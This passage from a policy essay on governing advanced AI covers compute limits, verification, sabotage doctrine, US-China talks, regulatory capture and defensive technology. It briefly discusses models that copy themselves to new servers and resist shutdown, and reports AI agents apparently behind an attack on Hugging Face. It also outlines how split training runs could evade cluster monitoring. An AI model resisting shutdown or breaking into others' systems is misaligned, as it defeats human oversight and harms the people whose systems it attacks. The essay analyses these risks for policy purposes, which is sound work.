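A developer could also get round the limit on cluster size by splitting one training run among several clusters. At the speed assumed above, sixty clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and their chips would cost only about $30 million. Exchanging data over the internet would slow the run, but companies and smaller groups keep publishing better ways to do it. Barnett suggests several responses, including capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and having internet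 providers look for suspicious traffic, though a competent adversary might evade them. Lowering the 16-chip limit would mean inspecting many more offices and universities.

### Why a finished model is harder to control

Barnett argues that governments should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. A company may need 100,000 chips to train one but only a few to run it. A ban on training therefore requires inspectors to watch the large data centres, while a ban on using a finished model could require them to watch every small cluster in the world.

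Deleting the model would not solve this, because a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Developers train a model on many chips at once and save intermediate versions, and even the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte. Someone might have copied the weights before the inspectors arrived, and the developer could do this more easily than any thief.

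The problem is worst for models that can automate AI research. A company could run many copies of such a model to search for better algorithms without starting another large training run, and interviews with human researchers would no longer reveal who was doing the forbidden work. Barnett also considers models that could copy themselves to new servers and resist being shut down. Even shutting down the global internet might not stop such a model.

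Barnett's definition of a dangerous model includes any model, even a harmless one, that could substantially help to develop a harmful one. Since METR found that Anthropic's models already speed up the company's own progress, a strict reader might conclude that such models exist and that it is too late to rely on limits on training alone. Barnett does not claim to know where the point of no return lies. Nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or which model will pass that point, and Barnett uses this uncertainty to argue for acting early. The argument supports precautions with few downsides better than it supports an immediate halt, since the same uncertainty means a halt could come years before it was necessary.

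Several of the dangers Barnett lists are political. People may come to depend on AI and oppose limits on it, and AI companies may use their growing wealth to lobby against such limits. Governments may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres, or stockpile chips because they expect a ban. A war between the United States and China would end any negotiation. Barnett considers company influence and refusals of inspection reversible, but algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, because a method can't be made secret again once it is published.

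Past arms control gives some reason to think governments might change their minds about inspections. Under the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites even though they deeply distrusted each other. But AI inspections may be harder to accept, because an inspector watching a leading AI company at work might learn how its next model improves on the last, while a nuclear inspector could count warheads without learning how to build a better one.

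For now, Barnett recommends measures that let AI development continue. Governments could keep the chip supply chain concentrated, fund research on monitoring, and require new chips to have location checks that their owners cannot switch off. They could also steer small customers towards renting computing power instead of buying chips, which would keep the chips in large data centres.

### Enforcement

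Detecting a violation is useful only if somebody acts on it. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, members would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and would stop selling chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. If these measures failed, members could disrupt the forbidden project by other means.

Sanctions may be too slow, because a country that expelled its inspectors and had a million H100s could, in about two weeks, perform as many operations as it took to train Grok 4. Scher and colleagues admit that leaving the chips intact makes this breakout time short. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but the world would lose the use of existing AI. Sanctions are also least convincing against the United States and China, because few other countries could afford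 to impose them.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a faster kind of enforcement in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project if it saw the rival trying to gain decisive superiority. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. If every major power expects this, none has much to gain from seeking such superiority. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they wanted governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build data centres far from cities.

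Critics, including analysts at RAND, doubt that nuclear deterrence is a good model for deterring a bid for AI superiority. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for AI superiority looks much like ordinary AI development until a late stage. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas a state would have to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, based on a guess about what the rival's model would be able to do. Sabotage might also delay the rival by only a few months if the rival kept copies of the weights elsewhere. Bombing a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

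Mistakes would become likely over a long enough period. If intelligence agencies had a 5 per cent chance each year of mistaking a lawful project for a forbidden one, the chance of at least one such mistake over 20 years would be 64 per cent. Barnett argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would also be frightened enough to use force against others. That may be true, but frightened leaders also act on weaker evidence.

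The threat of sabotage can also hinder or help inspections. A government that fears attack has a reason to hide its data centres and put them underground, which makes verification harder. It also has a reason to invite inspectors in, if that would convince its rival not to attack. An attack would be easier to prevent if the parties agreed on inspections first and reserved sabotage for proven violations.

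Kokotajlo's plan tries to make sabotage possible without bloodshed. Each country would give its rival a switch that could destroy any computing capacity built after the deal, or would put new data centres in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China might build in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory. If the deal collapsed, both sides would return to roughly the computing power they had before it. But a rival could also use the switch in an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan, so a government might hesitate to run its hospitals or banks on these computers.

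### The dialogue between the United States and China

The two governments are a long way from any of this. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not limit the talks to machines far more capable than people. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. China's State Council announced the same two measures the next day but called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing "in November 2026". Neither account of these measures includes a limit on AI.

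In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the US and China had begun the work by establishing a dialogue. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, he expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. This relates to the second of Amodei's four agreements, but exchanging methods is a much weaker commitment than requiring tests. Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the incident channel.

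A working US-China channel for AI incidents would need institutions that neither country fully has. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says that each government must first make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Triolo says a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says that news of an incident affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both leaders.

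The July attack on Hugging Face shows why the threshold would be hard to set. OpenAI took nine days to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing might have spent that time wondering whether the US government was behind the attack. Notice would have come too late to help if it was required only after a company had confirmed the cause. But if companies had to report every suspicion, they would reveal to a rival many security failures that turned out to be harmless.

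Officials have reasons for keeping the talks modest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship can bear. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, so it is unwilling to freeze the current order. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American "monopolistic hegemony", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

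Amodei's plan gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion. In his November essay he welcomed the incident channel and again called for coordination with China on safety, but he also wanted the United States to keep its export controls. The New Indian Express points out that he is asking his country both to slow down and to widen its lead. Whatever the plan's merits as security policy, China would be accepting limits from a rival that was also trying to keep it behind.

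The same article describes a model of a two-country race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it. The follower stops sprinting if it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. This result fits the earlier point that fear of disaster can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and it suggests that honest reports of accidents could help an agreement more than one might expect. However, the result depends on the assumptions of a simple model, and chip controls can still slow a follower that refuses to stop.

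Barnett proposes that the two governments also tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their companies' unreleased models have become. The locations would probably be easier to share, because most large data centres are already visible to satellites and each side could check the other's list without sending an inspector.

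## The case against central control, and defence as an alternative

Inspectors, regulators and licensing bodies can restrain AI only if they have power over it. Many critics think this power is more dangerous than most of what it would prevent. Some would rather strengthen defences such as faster software repair and cleaner indoor air, which protect people no matter who has the dangerous tools.

### Who writes the rules

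Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun of Meta made a similar charge a month later, after Anthropic described a largely automated cyberattack and a senator called for tougher regulation. He said companies were using questionable studies to get rules that would shut out open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. Le Pogam made a similar argument against the November 2026 speed limit, saying that large companies would write the rules and keep smaller ones out.

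Albergotti (2025) judges in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say about the danger. But sincere people can still write rules that favour their own company. If audits, security and lawyers cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on these, while one with $100 million would spend half. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned, and notes that his fears did not lead him to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf wants outside monitoring backed by serious government penalties, as in banking.

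Companies can also use their influence to make rules too weak. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz objects that the attack on Hugging Face would have fallen below the bill's threshold of $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. Opponents of regulation spend heavily too. Meta put $65 million into the midterm elections before withdrawing $25 million of it.

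Congress could reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting developers well below the frontier and paying for audits from a common fund. Open-weight models are a harder problem, because a law that required every developer to monitor users or be able to withdraw its model would in effect ban open release. A particular hazard may justify such a ban, but legislators should then name the hazard and defend the ban openly.

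### The power to block

The June 2026 export-control order shows how a government might use a power to block models. It barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company had to switch both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. S&P Global (2026) reports that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required.

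The department lifted the controls on 30 June. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that neither side explained what technical changes had led to the reversal. Officials may have had good reasons for the order, since a partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards (though Anthropic disputed how serious this was), but outsiders could not judge those reasons.

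The Trump administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. In March the defence secretary had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a label generally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to suspend the label but a district judge paused it. A government that can take a company's best product off the market without explanation can pressure the company in unrelated disputes, even if it never uses that power again.

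Anthropic's rival OpenAI was uneasy too. It limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Altman did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

A better law could limit this power in four ways:

- It could list the hazards that justify an order, so that officials could not block a model because they dislike its political answers.
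- It could require published reasons, with dangerous technical details removed.
- It could make an order expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. The June controls lasted 18 days, so the government would have had to persuade a judge before they ended.
- It could let the company appeal at once.

Anthropic and Mowshowitz disagree about when the court should step in. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, wants the Commerce Department to ask a judge before it blocks a model, and to support the request with an independent evaluator's assessment. Mowshowitz wants the government to block first and the company to challenge the order quickly, because some AI accidents cannot be undone. An immediate order that expires soon unless a judge approves it would address most of both concerns. But Cimino says the draft bill would leave existing export controls in place, so officials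 could use those controls to avoid the new safeguards. Congress would have to narrow the export control law as well.

### What regulators can know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can collect the knowledge an economy depends on, because it is scattered among millions of people. Critics of AI regulation make a similar case. Even Leicht (2026), who expects governments to try pacing, writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would mean in practice, and that supporting the idea is much easier than defending any of the flawed ways of doing it.

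Experts have also made confident predictions that turned out wrong. Today Headline's *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* summarises an August 2025 post in which Sacks argued that leading models were clustering around similar scores, whereas pessimists had expected one to improve itself and leave the rest behind. He was right about the clustering, and Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are still only a few months apart. But clustering does not mean that the models are under control, as the Hugging Face attack showed a year after his post.

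In *Society Is Not Software*, Littlejohn, who works at the conservative think tank American Compass, describes a government adviser who wanted to let AI spread and then pass laws against specific harms as they appeared. Littlejohn replies that ignorance is a reason for more caution. Following Edmund Burke, he argues that a society is easier to break than to repair, so the innovator should bear the burden of proof.

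Which of them is right depends on whether people can repair the damage. Waiting is sensible if a chatbot gives pupils bad homework help, because a school can change its policy next term, but it is a poor plan for an engineered epidemic. A regulator also needs to know less if it specifies the result, such as the share of attacks that safeguards must stop, and lets companies choose the method. An expiry date would make legislators review the rule once they know more.

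### The cost of delay

Sacks calls pre-release testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicts that models would wait in line for testing, that approval could take years, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and that China would win. House Speaker Mike Johnson also says that Congress would lose the race to China if it rushed to regulate, according to TheWrap. The risk of losing the lead depends on how much Chinese companies learn from American models, and it is small under milder rules.

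Delay can also cause deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that treatments discovered with AI would save 500,000 people a year. In the earlier toy example, a 90-day wait delayed progress by 87 days in total. If every treatment arrived 87 days late, about 119,000 people who might have lived would die. The delay would still save lives on balance if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed 100 million people by more than 0.12 percentage points. Nobody knows the number of lives treatments would save or the reduction in risk well enough to settle the question this way.

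The delay would do less harm if the law exempted specialised medical models. Clinical trials also take years, so a new model that arrives three months late may not delay a drug by three months. A legal deadline for the testers would prevent the queue that Sacks fears, though they might then approve a model they had not finished examining.

*The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) argues that slower, smoother AI development now will lead to faster progress in the long run. The history of nuclear power gives this some support. Nielsen thinks public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them. A serious AI accident could provoke a similar reaction and delay useful AI by decades.

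### Who ends up with the capability

Restrictions on access can leave the strongest AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that open models would spread power more widely and let large institutions check smaller bad actors. In August 2026 he wrote that the power and benefits of advanced AI should not be concentrated in a handful of companies, institutions or governments (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Sacks estimates that open models offer 80 to 90 per cent of the capability for 10 to 20 per cent of the price.

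Zuckerberg has qualified his position, writing in 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. The company later delayed its Muse model for several months to improve security. He cites that delay as evidence that companies can restrain themselves. He argues that they have reason to, because they face liability for harm and customers will not want agents that ignore instructions. Constantin (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence*, reports that plaintiffs are using his argument in a lawsuit against four of Meta's rivals.

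Liability works slowly. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) notes that Meta had just agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. The payment comes long after the alleged harm, and Meta can afford it, whereas no company could afford to pay for the damage from a pandemic. Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's essay on the November proposal, wants safety laws as well as liability, and says that a company that obeys those laws should still be open to lawsuits.

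Rules that limit only releases raise the most serious worry about concentrated power. Freedom Bunker reports that, according to people familiar with internal debates, Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. If the law keeps such a model from the public but lets its owner use it freely, the owner gains an advantage over everyone else. Rules on internal use, and evaluators who can publish what they find, would reduce that advantage. An end date for restricted access would also reduce it, in cases where defenders can first repair the weaknesses the model could exploit.

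### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed, and a black one by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball because they need materials that are hard to produce, but nobody knew that before physicists worked out how to make them. If anyone could have built a bomb from household materials, cities might not have survived.

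Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments cannot reliably stop people before they act, no global authority can reliably solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few will want to cause destruction.

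Ordinary policing would not be enough if weapons of mass destruction were easy to make. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight.

Bostrom imagined an extreme remedy in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. AI would monitor the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Other dangerous technologies would require stronger global governance, for example a weapon that rewarded whichever state struck first. Bostrom did not claim that his "vulnerable world hypothesis" was true, and he recognised that such powers of surveillance and governance could support tyranny. He thought the hypothesis gave some reason to develop these powers, though perhaps not a decisive one.

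Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He has considered whether people could design provably beneficial surveillance, but calls this speculative. In American politics, the proposal nearest to Bostrom's conclusion is a permanent ban on superintelligence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026) quotes one of the ban's sponsors, Representative Greg Casar, who considers Amodei's plan far too weak.

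Bostrom and the critics of central control disagree about whether defence can keep up with attack. If protection improves as fast as the cheapest means of mass destruction, a society can let dangerous knowledge spread and survive the occasional attack. If it does not, a single attack may be enough to destroy the society, and only control over who has the technology will help. The answer can differ between technologies, so a person can accept strict control of one without accepting surveillance of everything.

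### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a programme for winning that contest without central control in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, where the "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. The name is a response to "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. Buterin instead wants to speed up technologies that make a society easier to protect, including secure software, tools for checking information, vaccines and air cleaning. He argues that people stay freer where defence is easy, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example.

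Decentralisation separates d/acc from the broader idea of favouring protective technologies. An air filter protects everyone in a room without anyone having to decide who deserves it. A national network of cameras may also prevent attacks, but it protects people only while its operators can be trusted.

Buterin still thinks an emergency brake might be necessary. In a January 2025 follow-up, he preferred to begin with liability rules. He suggested that, if those were not enough, large AI chips should need regular signed permission from several international bodies to keep running. These bodies could then cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The permission would cover all such chips or none, so the bodies could not use it to favour a friendly company, but withholding it would stop a hospital's chips along with a weapons laboratory's.

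### Paying for protection

Forethought proposes that governments speed up AI that helps people deal with the risks of other AI. Its examples include forecasting, policy analysis, rapid education and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Forethought calls these abilities "artificial wisdom" and argues that a country can gain even when its rival has some of them, because a treaty needs two willing governments.

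Governments could pay for these systems with grants, prizes or advance purchase commitments, or build them as part of an international project. A grant pays for work before anyone knows whether it will succeed, while a prize pays the winner afterwards. In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that does not yet exist if it meets a stated standard. A company with a 25 per cent chance of success and $100 million in costs would need a promise worth more than $400 million to expect a profit. The government would pay nothing if every company failed.

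In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation used this method for pneumococcal vaccines, pledging $1.5 billion to subsidise them for poor countries if the makers kept the long-term price at or below $3.50 a dose. The subsidy also depended on countries asking for the vaccine. A similar condition would be a useful safeguard for AI, because Forethought suggests measuring success with benchmarks, and companies can train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it useful.

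### Software repair

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, is the clearest recent example of a prize for defensive AI producing results. In the final, in August 2025, automated systems searched widely used open-source software in which the organisers had planted flaws. According to DARPA, they found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Each task cost about $152 on average. The winning team received $4 million, and DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source, which is close to what Buterin recommends.

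Finding a flaw and writing a repair can be cheap, but installing the repair may not be. An attacker might find a flaw for about $1,270, the average cost in OpenAI's Linux search. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 devices and spends $50 on each to test and install an update. It would spend $100,000 on one repair, almost 80 times what the attacker spent. If automatic updates reduced the cost to 50 cents per device, the hospital would spend $1,000. A programme that pays for easier updates may do more for this hospital than one that finds more flaws.

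Some weaknesses take far longer to repair. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz reports that the US government and eight large technology companies are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Replacing encryption means changing software, devices and the systems they communicate with, which large organisations can rarely do in weeks. AI may also be weakening the replacements. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that unreleased Claude models helped develop a new algorithm related to the mathematics behind two major encryption standards. Defenders can win in ordinary software if updates become easy, but may need years of warning when the fault is in something every system shares.

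### Protection against pandemics

Biological defence is slower. Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants to cut the time needed for a new vaccine to 100 days. Even then, people would need other protection from a fast-spreading virus while they waited.

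Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others and each round of infection takes five days. If nothing slowed the virus and it did not run out of people to infect, the twentieth round, about 100 days after the first case, would produce about 91 million new infections. If cleaner air and good masks halved transmission, that round would produce about 87 new infections. To keep the outbreak from growing, these measures would have to cut transmission by at least 60 per cent (1 − 1/2.5).

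Filters and germ-killing lamps suit d/acc well because they work against unfamiliar germs and need no central authority to decide who is dangerous. But they help only if people install them before an outbreak, and fitting them in schools, offices and trains would take years. An attacker would probably spend much less than the defenders. Cleaner air also reduces influenza and colds, though, which offsets some of the cost even if no attack ever comes.

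Funding for protection has been inconsistent. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to redesign. In November 2025 OpenAI led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, a company that uses AI to prepare defences against biological threats.

Until physical defences are widespread, preventing attacks is much cheaper than surviving them. DNA screening is one of the cheapest ways to prevent them, but it works well only if every supplier has to take part. Decentralised defence against pandemics therefore depends, for now, on at least one compulsory rule.
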